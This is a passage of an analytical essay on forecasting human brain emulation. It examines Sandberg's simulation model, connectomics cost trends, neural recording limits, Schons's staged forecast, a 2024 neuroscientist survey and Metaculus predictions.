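Suppose the program draws level 6, which needs 10²⁵ operations a second, and a budget of $100 million. A dollar then has to buy 10¹⁷ operations a second, which happens in 2058 on the curve drawn for this run. Industrial scanning research starts in 2026 and takes 13 years, so the scan is ready in 2039. The neuroscientists need 24 years and finish in 2050. Emulation arrives in 2058 because computing power is the last requirement to be met, 19 years after the scan.

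If only the level changes, from 6 to 5, a dollar has to buy just 10¹⁴ operations a second, and the same curve reaches that point in, say, 2044. The hardware is ready 14 years earlier than before, but the emulation arrives only 8 years earlier, in 2050, because the neuroscience isn't ready until then. Computing keeps getting cheaper in the meantime. If it does so steadily along this curve, a project that could have afforded to run one emulation in 2044 can run almost 20 in 2050.

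The final example returns to level 6, but computing power levels off at 10¹⁶ operations a second per dollar. The project needs ten times that, so this run never produces an emulation, no matter how good the scan is.

### What 100,000 runs gave

A quarter of the successful runs produced an emulation by 2053, half by 2064 and three quarters by 2080. Only 2.4% did so before 2040. Sandberg drew attention to the shape of the distribution as much as to the median, noting that within a few decades the probability rises from negligible to a level governments would have to care about.

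Another 20% of all runs never produced an emulation, because computing stopped getting cheaper before the project could afford enough of it. Sandberg put this figure in a footnote and warned against treating it as a serious estimate of the chance of failure.

The last technology to arrive was hardware in 56% of runs, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. These percentages must leave out the failures. In a version with older computer data, 51% of runs failed for lack of hardware, yet hardware was the last to arrive in only 32%, which is possible only if the second figure covers successful runs alone. Multiplying by the share of runs that succeeded gives the picture for all runs:

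| What decided the run | Newer computer data | Older computer data |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware arrived last | 45% | 16% |
| Neuroscience arrived last | 28% | 25% |
| Scanning arrived last | 6% | 8% |
| Hardware never became good enough | 20% | 51% |

Hardware is the deciding factor in about two thirds of runs with either data set. The choice of data mostly determines whether a run with a hardware problem produces emulation late or never.

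### Different assumptions about computers

The first two versions of the paper used the older data, which the economist William Nordhaus compiled in 2001, and gave a median of 2059. Sandberg then switched to a 2006 dataset by Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee, which moved the median to 2064. He also tried replacing the S-curve with a plain exponential, in which computing power per dollar grows at the same percentage rate forever.

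| Version | 25% of successful runs by | 50% by | 75% by | Runs that never succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-curve, newer data | 2053 | 2064 | 2080 | 20% |
| S-curve, older data | 2047 | 2059 | 2074 | 51% |
| Plain exponential | 2101 | 2115 | 2129 | none for lack of hardware |

Although endless exponential growth eventually reaches any requirement, it gives the latest dates because a single growth rate has to fit the whole history of computing, including its slow decades. The S-curve can follow the faster progress after 2000 before it levels off.

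Sandberg wrote that the alternative data and curves "do not change the conclusions drastically". That is fair for the conclusion that emulation could go from very unlikely to likely within a few decades, but it is hard to accept for the date. With the exponential curve, only a quarter of the runs have succeeded by 2101, so the chance by 2064 must be very small. The estimate of 50% by 2064 therefore depends on fitting one particular curve to computer prices.

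Prices since 2014 are a rough check on which line was better. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, found that the performance per dollar of AI chips rose by about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025. At that rate, it rises tenfold in just under six years. The trend over a longer period is similar. Nvidia's GB300 gives about 37 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's P100 chip did in 2016.

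At the end of 2025, the average dollar spent on these chips bought about 9 × 10¹⁰ low-precision (16-bit) operations a second. If that figure keeps growing 49% a year, a project with $32 million could afford the roadmap's level 5 in about 2046 and its level 6 in about 2064. The error range on Epoch AI's growth rate gives a range of 2055 to 2075 for level 6. These dates cover only hardware and are probably too early, because they assume the chips run at their theoretical peak speed and leave out the cost of the servers around them. A brain simulation would run below that peak because it spends much of its time moving data between chips. Even so, the dates are much closer to the S-curve results than to 2115, so the exponential version was probably too pessimistic about the decades we can check so far.

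In the hardware part of the model, Sandberg says that emulation is unlikely to be feasible if it needs more than 10²⁷ MIPS, "roughly proteome level simulations". But the roadmap's requirement for that level (level 7, which tracks proteins) is 10²⁶ operations a second, or only 10²⁰ MIPS. Somebody probably wrote MIPS instead of operations per second. The mistake is harmless if it affected only the text, but if it was also in the program, every requirement was a million times too high, which would delay the hardware by about 35 years at the recent rate of progress.

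The model also leaves electricity out of the budget. In a separate calculation, Sandberg found that most of the emulations would use much more energy than a living brain, and some would use more than the whole world's electricity production. Better efficiency cannot eliminate an ordinary computer's energy use, because erasing a bit of information always releases a minimum amount of heat. At room temperature, a machine that performed 10²⁵ operations a second and erased one bit in each would need at least 29 kilowatts, compared with about 20 watts for a brain. A project in one of the early, hardware-limited runs might therefore be able to buy its computer but not power it.

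### From "if it ever arrives" to a probability

The median of 2064 counts only successful runs. To get the model's own probability of an emulation by 2064, one has to put the failures back in:

80% × 50% = 40%.

The 40% would hardly change if we rejected the 20% failure rate on the grounds that Sandberg himself didn't take it seriously and that computing is unlikely to stop getting cheaper forever. In the failed runs, hardware improves too slowly for what the brain requires. If it kept improving gradually instead of stopping, most of these runs would presumably produce an emulation long after 2064, so they would still count as failures on that date. The median for all runs would change, however, because it would exist but fall in about 2072.

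The version using the older data has the earlier median, 2059, but is less optimistic overall. That median counts only successful runs, and over half of the runs fail. As a result, the chance of an emulation by 2064 is only about 29%, and there is no overall median.

All of this assumes that a brain can be emulated in the first place, and the chance of that is the one Sandberg says "cannot be estimated". Write *f* for the chance that emulation is feasible in principle. Then

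probability by 2064 = *f* × 80% × 50% = *f* × 40%.

| Chance that emulation is feasible (*f*) | By 2053 | By 2064 | By 2080 | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 4% | 6% | 8% |
| 30% | 6% | 12% | 18% | 24% |
| 50% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| 70% | 14% | 28% | 42% | 56% |
| 90% | 18% | 36% | 54% | 72% |

Someone who will say only that *f* lies between 10% and 90% thus gets an imprecise probability of 4% to 36% for 2064. That range is wide, but it can still guide a decision. In the earlier example, an option costs 1 and pays 10 if uploads exist by 2075. Roughly two thirds of the successful runs, or about 54% of all runs, have produced an emulation by then. If such an emulation counts as an upload, the option breaks even when *f* is about 19%. A buyer who trusts the rest of the model therefore needs to decide only whether the chance that emulation is feasible is above or below about one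 in five.

*f* should cover only the doubts that the model leaves out, or the same doubt will be counted twice. For example, a person may think emulation is infeasible mainly because it would need to track every protein, or something finer still. The model already covers some of that doubt, because in some runs it draws a fine level of detail and no project can ever afford the computer.

The simulation leaves out the possibility that nobody tries to emulate a brain. Armstrong and Sotala, in a review of predictions about AI, classified the 2008 roadmap as a plan, meaning a prediction that people will succeed if they decide to carry out certain steps. The simulation assumes that they do decide, since in every run an industrial effort to scan whole brains starts by 2044. A war or a loss of interest among funders might prevent that. Anyone who considers this a serious possibility would need to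 multiply the probabilities for the dates in the table by another factor, though a late start would only delay emulation.

Sandberg's refusal to put a number on feasibility is slightly inconsistent with the rest of his method. He also thinks there is most likely no way to estimate progress on an open-ended problem such as interpreting a scan, yet he gives that a distribution with a standard deviation of 30 years. A critic could ask why he guesses at this but not at feasibility. The practical answer is that he needs some figure for the neuroscience to get any dates at all, whereas he can leave feasibility out and let readers multiply the results by their own estimate of it, though most readers don't.

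### How much of this is guesswork

Sandberg says people should take the predictions "with a great deal of salt", because the model mostly combines probability distributions that he guessed. With 100,000 runs, chance would typically shift a 50% result by less than a fifth of a percentage point. More runs would reduce this error further, but they wouldn't make the guesses about brains any more reliable.

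His other admission, that the right reference class will become known too late to help, is more damaging. Interpreting a brain scan might turn out to be like deciphering the genetic code, which biologists did within a few years in the 1960s, or like curing cancer, which researchers have worked on for far longer and still can't do reliably. By the time neuroscientists have learned enough to tell which comparison is right, they will probably be too far along to need it. Sandberg suggests that breaking the problem into smaller parts may remove some of the uncertainty.

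Sandberg's model strongly supports the case for refusing to give odds, because its neuroscience date has no track record and, he says, will get one only when it is too late.

Sandberg's defence is that the assumptions are at least explicit, so other people can change them to see the effect and replace them as evidence comes in. Some evidence supports preferring this to an expert's unexplained opinion. Armstrong's *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* summarises a study he wrote with Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, which examined well-known predictions about AI and concluded that experts were generally overconfident and that models did better than expert judgement. However, the sample was small and hand-picked, and Armstrong is not entirely neutral, since Sandberg thanks him for encouraging this model.

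The defence also works in practice, at least for some inputs. Chip prices have already provided one test, and the starting date for industrial scanning can provide another. Suppose this date was equally likely to fall in any year from 2014 to 2044, and industrial scanning hasn't started by the end of 2026. The average starting date then moves from 2029 to 2035, which delays every scanning and neuroscience date by about six years on average. The median arrival date would move by less, because hardware is the bottleneck in most of the successful runs and doesn't depend on when scanning starts.

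No such test exists yet for the time it takes to interpret a scan. A reader can replace the 30-year spread with 15 or 60 years to see how the forecast changes, but the model gives no reason to prefer any of these. Interpretation was the last thing to arrive in 35% of the successful runs with the newer data and in 51% with the older data. If computing gets cheaper faster than expected, these percentages rise, and the forecast depends more on an interpretation time that nobody can yet check.

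The model is therefore more trustworthy for working out what follows from a set of beliefs than for choosing those beliefs. Someone who expects neuroscience to be solved by 2040 can use it to see that they should still expect to wait for powerful enough computers in many cases, but not to judge whether 2040 is reasonable.

### A breakthrough without much warning

Sandberg thinks it matters which technology comes last, whatever the date, because that affects how much warning people get. If hardware comes last, neuroscientists will already know how to turn a scan into a working model, and they can demonstrate it on small animals, whose brains need less computing. People would see emulated flies, then mice, then perhaps monkeys. They could estimate from computer prices when a human emulation would become affordable, and governments might have decades to prepare.

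If neuroscience matures last, the computers and scanners will be ready before anyone can make the models work. The field may seem stalled for so long that outsiders stop paying attention. Once someone solves the problem, nobody will have to wait for cheaper computers, and a scanned human brain may already be in storage. The first human emulation could therefore come soon after the first convincing mouse emulation.

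This is a problem for any plan to begin preparing once a mouse has been emulated. A mouse emulation in 2040 would leave time to act, because a human one would still cost a thousand times too much, but a mouse emulation in 2070 might leave very little. The time since the last visible success is therefore a poor guide to how close a human emulation is. A better guide would be what else would be missing if somebody solved the interpretation problem tomorrow. In 2026 the answer is reassuring, since no one can scan a whole human brain at the level of synapses, but it will become less so if scanning improves and the neuroscience does not.

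A breakthrough might not be so sudden. Interpreting a scan involves many smaller problems, such as inferring the strength of a synapse from its appearance and finding the rules by which it changes. Researchers would probably solve these one at a time and publish as they went. Specialists who read the relevant journals would then see an emulation coming, even if newspapers and governments did not.

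A neuroscience bottleneck also affects how many emulations there could be at the start. Sandberg measures this by the number that could run on $1 million of computing when the first one arrives. He takes $1 million as roughly the price at which an emulation could compete with a human worker. If hardware is the last requirement to be met, that number is at most one. A project that had to spend its whole $1 billion on a single emulation would get a thousandth of an emulation per million dollars, and the economy would have time to adjust as the price fell.

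If scanning or neuroscience is the last requirement to be met, many emulations could be running on the first day. The most tightly clustered half of the runs stayed below a thousand emulations per million dollars, but in the most extreme tenth the figure reached about 10¹⁶, more than a million for every person alive. Sandberg was unsure how much weight to give such results. They deserve very little, because they come from runs in which the brain is unexpectedly simple and computing has become extremely cheap, and some of those runs rely on the physically impossible hardware curves. Even a few hundred emulations per million dollars would shock employers and workers who had expected none.

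If scanning a brain remains difficult after everything else has become easy, the first emulations might all be copies of a few people.

### How the condition gets lost

In a short appendix passage on brain emulation, the RAND study of AGI forecasting by Sarma and colleagues reports an estimate of about 50% by 2064. It attributes the estimate to the 2008 roadmap, which Sandberg wrote with Nick Bostrom. The appendix doesn't list the 2014 simulation among its references, and it omits the estimate's condition, "if it ever arrives".

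Citing the wrong source makes RAND's other mistake harder to catch. The roadmap, which RAND cites, gives dates only for affordable computers. The 50% comes from the simulation, six years later, so a reader who checked the roadmap would not find the condition attached to it. The simulation paper includes that condition, "if it ever arrives", in the same sentence as the date, and Sandberg says in the opening paragraphs that emulation is possibly "not even feasible in theory".

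Sarma and colleagues do add that the timeline depends on which features of the brain turn out to be essential. That caution concerns only when emulation will arrive, not whether it will. According to their preface, language models did most of the drafting, while human researchers directed, checked and revised the text. This may or may not explain why the text drops a condition from the forecast, since people also make that mistake.

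Because of this error, a policymaker who reads the RAND passage will think human brain emulation has an even chance of arriving by 2064. The simulation gives a 40% chance if emulation is certain to be feasible, and 20% if feasibility is 50% likely. Someone who puts *f* at 10% should expect a 4% chance, which makes the quoted figure more than twelve times too high for them.

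## Estimates from costs and technical trends

Sandberg had to guess how long it would take to scan a brain and interpret the scan. Other forecasters start from prices. They find what each step costs per neuron or per cubic millimetre and how quickly that cost has been falling, then extend the trend to the year when a given budget would cover a brain of a given size. Sandberg did this for computers, but the method also works for microscopes and proofreaders, and anyone can check the prices.

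### A price per neuron

For a connectome, the basic sum is

cost = number of neurons × price per neuron.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the first worm connectome, from 1986, cost $16,500 per neuron, or about $5 million for the animal. Recent work on larval zebrafish costs roughly $100 per neuron. A mouse has 70 million neurons, so mapping its brain for $1 billion would mean spending about $14 per neuron, which Schons rounds to $10. The same budget for a human brain allows about one cent per neuron.

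If the price per neuron went from $16,500 to $100 between 1986 and 2024, it fell tenfold about every 17 years. The table extends that trend from two starting points because mouse neurons are larger, and proofreading alone costs about $1,000 for each one.

| Price in 2024 | Mouse at $10 per neuron | Human at $0.01 per neuron |
|---|---|---|
| $100 (small animals) | 2041 | 2093 |
| $1,000 (mouse) | 2058 | 2110 |

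These dates are for wiring only, and the human ones fall long after the late 2040s, when Schons suggests a whole human emulation could exist. A budget ten times larger brings each date forward by only 17 years, so his forecast depends on prices falling much faster than they have so far. They might, because the trend is based on only two data points and most of the remaining cost is proofreading, which software could take over. But the forecast would then depend much more on a judgement about software than on past prices.

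### The 2023 estimate for a mouse

*Scaling up connectomics*, published in 2023 by the British research charity Wellcome, is a plan for mapping a whole mouse brain with electron microscopes. According to Schons's summary, imaging would cost $200–300 million and take 20 microscopes five years, proofreading would add $7–21 billion, and the whole job could take 17 years. Wellcome estimated that proofreading would take about 100,000 person-years and called for investment to reduce the uncertainty in costs and timelines.

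Spread over 70 million neurons, 100,000 person-years comes to just under three hours per neuron, at a cost of $100 to $300. Schons gives 40 hours or more and $1,000 per neuron, which would come to $70 billion for the brain. The two estimates may assume different standards of correction. Their costs differ by a factor of three to ten, even though people already do this work and no forecasting is involved yet.

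### Three ways to cut the cost

By 2026 Schons thought that a project could map a full mouse brain in about five years for $100 million. He credits three advances.

Expansion microscopy could make brain mapping less expensive. Light microscopes cannot resolve details finer than about 200 nanometres, and many structures in the brain are 10 or 20 times smaller than that. Swelling the tissue twentyfold in every direction enlarges a 10-nanometre detail to 200 nanometres, which a light microscope can resolve. The volume grows 8,000-fold, so half a millilitre of mouse brain becomes four litres of gel. In *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains*, Payne (2024) expects this method to match the resolution and speed of electron microscopy at a tenth of the cost. Technicians can also stain the swollen tissue for particular proteins, such as receptors, which are mostly not visible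 with an electron microscope.

Another is protein barcoding, developed by E11 Bio, the non-profit where Payne works. Its researchers genetically modify neurons so that each makes a random combination of protein tags, then stain the tags with coloured antibodies. With 18 tags, each either present or absent, there are 2¹⁸ = 262,144 possible barcodes. If the tracing software loses a thin fibre, it can reconnect it to a fragment further on that has the same barcode. It can also keep touching pieces separate when their barcodes differ.

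In a whole mouse brain, about 270 neurons would share each of those barcodes, so the software would still have to consider where a fragment lies. Thirty tags would give about a billion combinations, but around 6% of neurons would still share a barcode with another. The 270 and 6% figures assume that all combinations are equally common. A more awkward limitation for uploads is that dead cells can't make the tags, so technicians would have to treat a person's brain while the person was still alive.

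The third is PATHFINDER, a neuron-tracing system from Google Research that works on ordinary grey images. A neural network trained on thousands of human-checked neurons scores how believable the shape would be if two fragments were joined. Schons reports that this cuts human proofreading by a factor of about 80. Google's researchers measured the gain on axons, the long output fibres of neurons, in a sample of mouse cortex.

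Payne's breakdown of the Wellcome figures makes it possible to see what these savings add up to.

| Step | Cost estimated in 2023 | Claimed saving | Cost after saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaging | $300 million | 10 times | $30 million |
| Aligning images and tracing neurons | $800 million | 10 to 100 times | $8–80 million |
| Proofreading | $7–21 billion | 80 times | $90–260 million |
| Total | $8–22 billion | | $130–370 million |

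Nobody has combined all of these savings in one project. The cheap imaging uses light, whereas Google tested PATHFINDER on electron microscope images. Still, the total agrees well with another estimate in Schons's essay, which puts a first mouse connectome in the "low hundreds of millions" of dollars and later ones in the tens of millions, once a laboratory has its microscopes. His $100 million figure looks to be at the optimistic end of the estimates.

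Payne writes that proofreading accounts for more than 95% of the cost. That is about right at the top of the Wellcome range, but the share is closer to 86% at the bottom. If proofreading were free and nothing else changed, a mouse connectome would still cost $1.1 billion. Storing the raw images in the cloud could cost another $1 billion, according to Payne, who wants computers to compress them as they arrive.

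The speed Schons quotes for PATHFINDER, 67,200 cubic microns of tissue per hour, gives a second check (a micron is a thousandth of a millimetre). *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, by Marblestone and Payne, puts the volume of a mouse brain at about 500 cubic millimetres. If the speed refers to hours of human work, a mouse brain would take 7.4 million hours, or 740 people working for five years. That is about 3,700 person-years, 27 times less than Wellcome's 100,000, which is a large improvement but well short of 80 times. At the labour costs implied by the Wellcome figures, proofreading alone would cost $260–780 million. To map a mouse brain for $100 million, researchers would need something better than PATHFINDER at that speed.

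Marblestone and Payne give an even lower estimate of about $30 million in the near future. But they say the old method needs "hundreds of person years" of proofreading, while Wellcome expected 100,000, so it is hard to tell what they are comparing. Payne's organisation also develops one of the technologies that would make the saving possible.

In three years, the quoted price of a mouse connectome fell about a hundredfold, which would have taken 34 years on the old trend. People can evidently forecast this step usefully by listing the costs, finding the largest, and revising the total when someone invents a way to reduce it. But the totals could still be badly wrong, because nobody has yet mapped a mouse brain at any of these prices. Since three inventions can cut an estimate a hundredfold, an unwelcome discovery could also raise it several times over. For example, Schons says that modelling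 a neuron's activity accurately might take hundreds of different molecular labels instead of a few.

### What researchers have actually mapped

Completed maps show what labour has cost in practice. For the fly, three projects published their proofreading effort.

| Fly connectome | Neurons | Person-years of proofreading | Neurons per person-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the brain, 2020 | about 25,000 | over 50 | under 500 |
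| Whole female brain, 2024 | 139,255 | 33 | 4,200 |
| Male brain and nerve cord, 2025 | 166,691 | 44 | 3,800 |

Proofreaders became more than eight times as productive in about four years, and then stopped improving. The first row comes from *A connectome and analysis of the adult Drosophila central brain*, and the second row's labour figure comes from UKRI's *First map of every neuron in an adult fly brain*. The third comes from *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the male fly map that appeared in *Cell* in September 2026.

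That comparison is rough because the maps differ in coverage and completeness. The male fly's map includes the nerve cord, the insect equivalent of a spinal cord. (SciTechDaily's *Scientists Mapped Every Neuron in a Fruit Fly* reported that a Harvard and Princeton team had published another map of a fly's brain and nerve cord in June.) Berg and colleagues traced essentially every neuron they could, yet only 40% of the detected connections have both ends on a proofread neuron. Most of the missing ends are on the receiving side, on fragments that nobody has attached to a cell. The map is therefore less complete than the term "complete connectome" suggests, but it probably still shows most of the important links, because strongly linked neurons share many synapses.

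Software is starting to help with those fragments. *Autoproof* (2025) describes a program that found 90% of the necessary joins with 20% of the usual effort. The program then processed a million unexamined fragments from the male fly and made 200,000 joins good enough to accept without human review. These joins raised the completeness of the connections by 1.3 percentage points, which suggests that the last connections take far more work than the first ones.

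Imaging also needs to become much faster. Berg and colleagues needed seven electron microscopes for 13 months to image 0.082 cubic millimetres. At that speed, Wellcome's 20 microscopes would need about 2,300 years to image a mouse brain, and the plan allows five. This comparison overstates the gap, since fly neurons are much finer than mouse neurons and need more precise images. But the cost per neuron for a fly is a poor guide to the cost of imaging a mouse brain.

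For the next target, the zebrafish, a team from Harvard, the Janelia Research Campus and Google recorded 70,000 neurons in one larva while it behaved, then scanned the same fish's brain. The project has cost more than $10 million since 2019, and Schons reports that the team expected to finish the connectome in 2026. In September, Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* still listed the larval zebrafish and the adult *Danionella*, another small fish, as near-term goals.

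The largest dense map of mouse brain tissue still covers only a cubic millimetre of visual cortex. Zanichelli and colleagues count about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses in it. The map came out in April 2025, and proofreading continues. The US National Institutes of Health is funding a map of about a thirtieth of the mouse brain by 2028, which would cover about 17 times as much tissue as the current map. It wants the infrastructure for mapping a whole mouse brain by 2033.

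Payne predicted a whole mouse connectome by the end of 2029, and Schons's five-year timeline ends around 2031. Researchers quoted in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* expect it to take another 10 to 15 years. These forecasts concern the same fairly well-defined event, so within a decade or so people will be able to say who was right. Someone who refuses to give odds on uploads therefore has much less reason to refuse to give them on a mouse connectome.

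### Recording lags behind wiring

To set a model's parameters, researchers also need to know what neurons do in a living brain. The best optical methods can follow about a million cells in a mouse, reading each one 20 times per second. A neuron can spike several times between two readings, so even these recordings blur individual spikes together.

Schons defines a full recording as 200 readings per second from every neuron, or 14 billion readings per second for a mouse and 17.2 trillion for a human. Recording would have to improve 700-fold to reach the mouse rate and 860,000-fold to reach the human rate. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the data rate has risen about a hundredfold since 2008, or tenfold every eight and a half years. If that trend continues, a full recording will be possible in about 2050 for a mouse and about 2075 for a human. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from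 a human brain simulation* describes a hundredfold gain over 25 years, but only in the number of neurons recorded. At that pace, the dates would be the early 2060s for a mouse and about 2100 for a human.

Even those dates may be too optimistic. The million cells all lie within a patch a few millimetres wide, because light doesn't reach far into living tissue. A bigger budget would buy more microscopes, but it wouldn't make light reach deeper. Electrodes can go deeper, but they damage the tissue they pass through.

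A small brain isn't necessarily easy to record. Researchers have recorded at most about half the neurons in a worm, and they held those worms still. In freely moving worms, they have recorded under a third. A crawling worm's head swings nearly twice its own width every second, and its body twists into shapes that no current tracking program can follow.

Schons's dates for mouse and human emulations are both earlier than these trends would deliver full recordings. He therefore expects builders to work without such recordings and infer how neurons behave from the structure and molecules of dead tissue. He calls this approach speculative and says researchers could learn what data it needs through studies costing tens of millions of dollars. That estimate covers only the studies, and nobody can say what a solution would cost or whether one exists.

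### A human-sized simulation in 2024

Computers can already simulate as many neurons as a human brain has. The Fudan group's 86-billion-neuron model averaged 600 synapses per neuron, between a fifth and a tenth of the real number. It took ten hours to simulate about five minutes of brain activity, mostly because chips had to wait for messages from other chips. Schons thinks that with better hardware, about 20,000 graphics processors could run a human brain made of the simplest possible neurons, and about 20 could run a mouse brain.

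The size of the largest brain simulation each year shows how many neurons a computer can run. Someone who had plotted that trend could have correctly predicted a human-sized simulation in the 2020s. But the wiring in that simulation was guesswork, and adding neurons with the wrong connections doesn't bring a model closer to any person's brain. The trend therefore can't be used to predict when a simulated brain would have someone's childhood memories.

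The worm is stronger evidence for the same point. Its wiring was available in 1986, and Schons estimates that a single chip from that decade could run about 2,000 simple neurons, more than six times as many as the worm has. A forecaster who considered only the cost of the map and the computer would have expected a worm emulation by the end of the 1980s, but there still isn't one forty years after the map. Davy Deng, a doctoral student at MIT who works on emulating small animals, told the McGovern Institute that a wiring diagram alone doesn't contain enough information to simulate a brain. He wants to add the chemical signature of each connection and recordings of the whole animal as it behaves.

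The worm is only one case, and few people have worked on it, so it doesn't show that a human emulation must come forty years or more after a human connectome. But the worm is the only species for which researchers have had both the wiring and enough computing power for decades, which makes it the best available test of forecasting emulation from the costs of mapping the wiring and of computing. Such a forecast would have missed by more than 35 years so far, because it left out the steps nobody knew how to do.

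### Schons's dates and their conditions

Schons's own forecast allows for the missing knowledge, mainly by making each stage depend on the one before. He starts with an animal that has fewer than a million neurons, such as a larval zebrafish or a fruit fly, which he thinks could be accurately emulated in three to eight years for about $100 million. If that works, the first convincing mouse emulation might cost about $1 billion and arrive in the 2030s, after Eon's target of 2028. The first human emulation might follow by the late 2040s, for tens of billions of dollars. He expects AI to speed up parts of this work but doubts that it can shorten the whole sequence.

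He then says that the costs could easily be ten times higher, and that the mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer. He calls his figures optimistic, and every error he mentions would make emulation later or more expensive. The late 2040s are therefore near the early end of his range, which extends to almost 2100, and shouldn't be quoted as his median. He also gives no probability that the small-animal stage will succeed, so readers would have to supply that number themselves to get an overall chance of human emulation by 2050 from his forecast.

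The human budget also needs prices to keep falling. Schons multiplies the cost of a mouse connectome by 1,000 and gets about $100 billion for the first human one, which is more than his budget for the entire emulation. That estimate uses today's equipment prices and assumes proofreading is essentially automated. The factor of 1,000 matches the ratio of neuron counts, but imaging costs depend more on volume. By the figures in *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance*, a human brain is about 3,000 times the size of a mouse's, which would raise the cost to $300 billion. Proofreading a human connectome at PATHFINDER's quoted speed would take about 11 million person-years. The brain tissue would fill about 12 cubic metres if expanded twentyfold in each dimension.

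Schons is forecasting a generic emulation, and his costs don't include reading a particular person's memories from a preserved brain. None of this therefore gives a date for an upload.

Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026) give a similar date in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, a roadmap that grew out of a workshop of about seventy researchers and programme managers at the US National Science Foundation. They published it in April and revised it in October. They consider a coarse-grained "twin" of the mouse brain feasible within five years, a primate twin within ten, and a functional twin of the human brain within twenty, or by about 2046. They don't give costs or probabilities.

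This only weakly supports Schons, because the two forecasts are about different things. A coarse-grained mouse twin could leave out much of what a mouse emulation needs, and the roadmap doesn't specify how closely the human twin must match a real brain's internal activity. Its dates are also goals in a plan that needs funding. Zador and colleagues admit that five-year projections in fast-moving fields tend to be too optimistic, but think ten- and twenty-year ones tend to be too cautious, citing the Human Genome Project. That project is a favourable comparison because its scientists knew from the start what they had to read, whereas the roadmap calls brain anatomy "necessary but not sufficient".

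Daniel Eth, Juan-Carlos Foust and Brandon Whale identified much the same gap in 2013, when they looked at whether human emulation could arrive by 2063 and judged that it probably would. They divided the job into scanning a brain, turning the scan into a model, running the model, and simulating a body and its surroundings. They were least sure about tiny probes that could collect data from inside a living brain. Scanning and computing have improved greatly since then, but researchers still can't record most of a living mammal's brain, and Schons's plan depends on finding a way to manage without those recordings.

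## Expert surveys, crowd forecasts and the record of past predictions

Forecasters can use prices to estimate when a connectome will arrive, but the step from a brain's structure to its function has no price, so they have to judge how long it will take. One way to improve on a single person's judgement is to ask many people. Zeleznikow-Johnston's group surveyed neuroscientists in 2024, and Metaculus, a website where anyone can forecast future events, has collected estimates on brain emulation since 2016. The two groups' median dates for a human emulation are about 50 years apart. Nobody can check either date yet, but people have been promising simulated brains since at least 2008, and some of those promises can be checked because their deadlines have passed.

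### The 2024 survey

Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues sent a survey to researchers who had published on engrams, the physical traces that memories leave in a brain, and to contributors to COSYNE, a computational neuroscience conference. Thirty-three of the 273 engram researchers with working email addresses replied (12.1%), as did 279 of the 3,830 COSYNE contributors (7.3%). Of these 312 people, 230 answered every compulsory question.

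Few people replied, so enthusiasts for uploading may be over-represented. The invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, which gave them no special reason to accept, but sceptics could still have quit when they reached the questions about emulation. About a quarter of those who started the survey did not finish it. Two of the three researchers work for organisations involved in preserving brains, which gives them an interest in the answers. The researchers published the full questionnaire, so readers can check it for slanted wording.

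The survey defined an emulation as a copy of an original brain's internal causal structure so close that nobody could tell its responses from those of the biological brain. That is nearly an upload, and much more than the generic emulation that Schons suggests for the late 2040s. Respondents gave the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that somebody would have emulated at least one worm, one mouse and one human. They had to choose the nearest year from a list of every tenth year from 2025 to 2095, then 2125, 2150, 2200 and "Never".

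| Species | Median 10% year | Median 50% year | Median 90% year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The human dates are less exact than they look. Anyone with a year between 2110 and about 2137 in mind would have rounded it to 2125. The 2200 date is even less exact, because a person whose 90% year was 2500 had to pick either 2200 or "Never".

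The dates also fit badly with what the same people said about whether emulation is possible. The median respondent gave a 40% chance that someone could in theory use a perfectly preserved animal brain, plus recordings of brain activity from other members of the species, to build an emulation that reproduced the animal's long-term memories. When recordings from that animal's own brain cells were added, the median rose to 62%. Yet at least half of the respondents were 90% confident of a human emulation by about 2200, and a person can't consistently be 90% sure that something will happen but only 62% sure that it is possible.

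Some respondents may have expected builders to use another method, such as recording every neuron in a living brain. The medians might also come from partly different groups of respondents. But respondents could easily have answered the question about dates by thinking about how fast technology moves, forgetting their own doubts about feasibility. In that case the 2125 median is partly a forecast conditional on feasibility, even though "Never" was an option.

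### A median between two camps

If 45 out of 100 neuroscientists expected a human emulation in 2065, 10 in 2125 and 45 in 2200, the median would be 2125, even though 90 of them expected a different date. The median would be the same if all 100 had said 2125.

Respondents estimated the chance that a well-preserved brain keeps enough information for someone to decode at least some long-term memories. The median was 41%, but the answers had two peaks, one near 10% and one near 75%, so relatively few people gave an estimate close to the median.

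The camps probably disagree about whether structure alone is enough. On a related question, 45.6% of respondents agreed that someone could in principle read a specific memory from a static map of a brain, and 32.1% disagreed. When asked what else would be needed, 46.5% chose recordings of changing neural activity. More respondents, 70.5%, agreed that memories are mainly in the connections between neurons and the strengths of those connections, rather than in finer molecular detail. Some of them were unsure, commenting that it could "go either way" or that their answer was "wild speculation".

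A split like this is more useful to know about than a shared estimate of 41%, because a single success at decoding a memory would refute one of the two camps. If everyone instead said 41% because the evidence is thin, more evidence of the same sort would change their estimates slowly.

Specialists were divided as well. Engram researchers gave a lower median estimate than the COSYNE group on decoding memories, 30% against 50%, but only about 25 specialists finished the survey, so the difference could easily be chance (*p* = 0.10). Self-rated expertise in memory, brain preservation or neural modelling was nearly unrelated to people's answers, with correlations between −0.08 and 0.14 on a scale from −1 to 1. Answers correlated much more strongly, at 0.76, with what respondents thought other neuroscientists would say. Respondents seem to have assumed that their colleagues agreed with them, though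 many did not.

These comparisons concern memory, so they don't show that experts and other neuroscientists agree about dates. They do suggest why expertise might not help. Engram researchers can switch on a mouse's memory with light, but none of them has read a memory from a dead brain, so they are extrapolating on that question, as other neuroscientists are.

### Forecasts on Metaculus

As of October 2025, 173 people had made forecasts on the Metaculus question *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019). Their median was November 2073. The crowd gave a 25% chance that it would happen before January 2042 and a 25% chance that it would not happen until after 2207, if at all.

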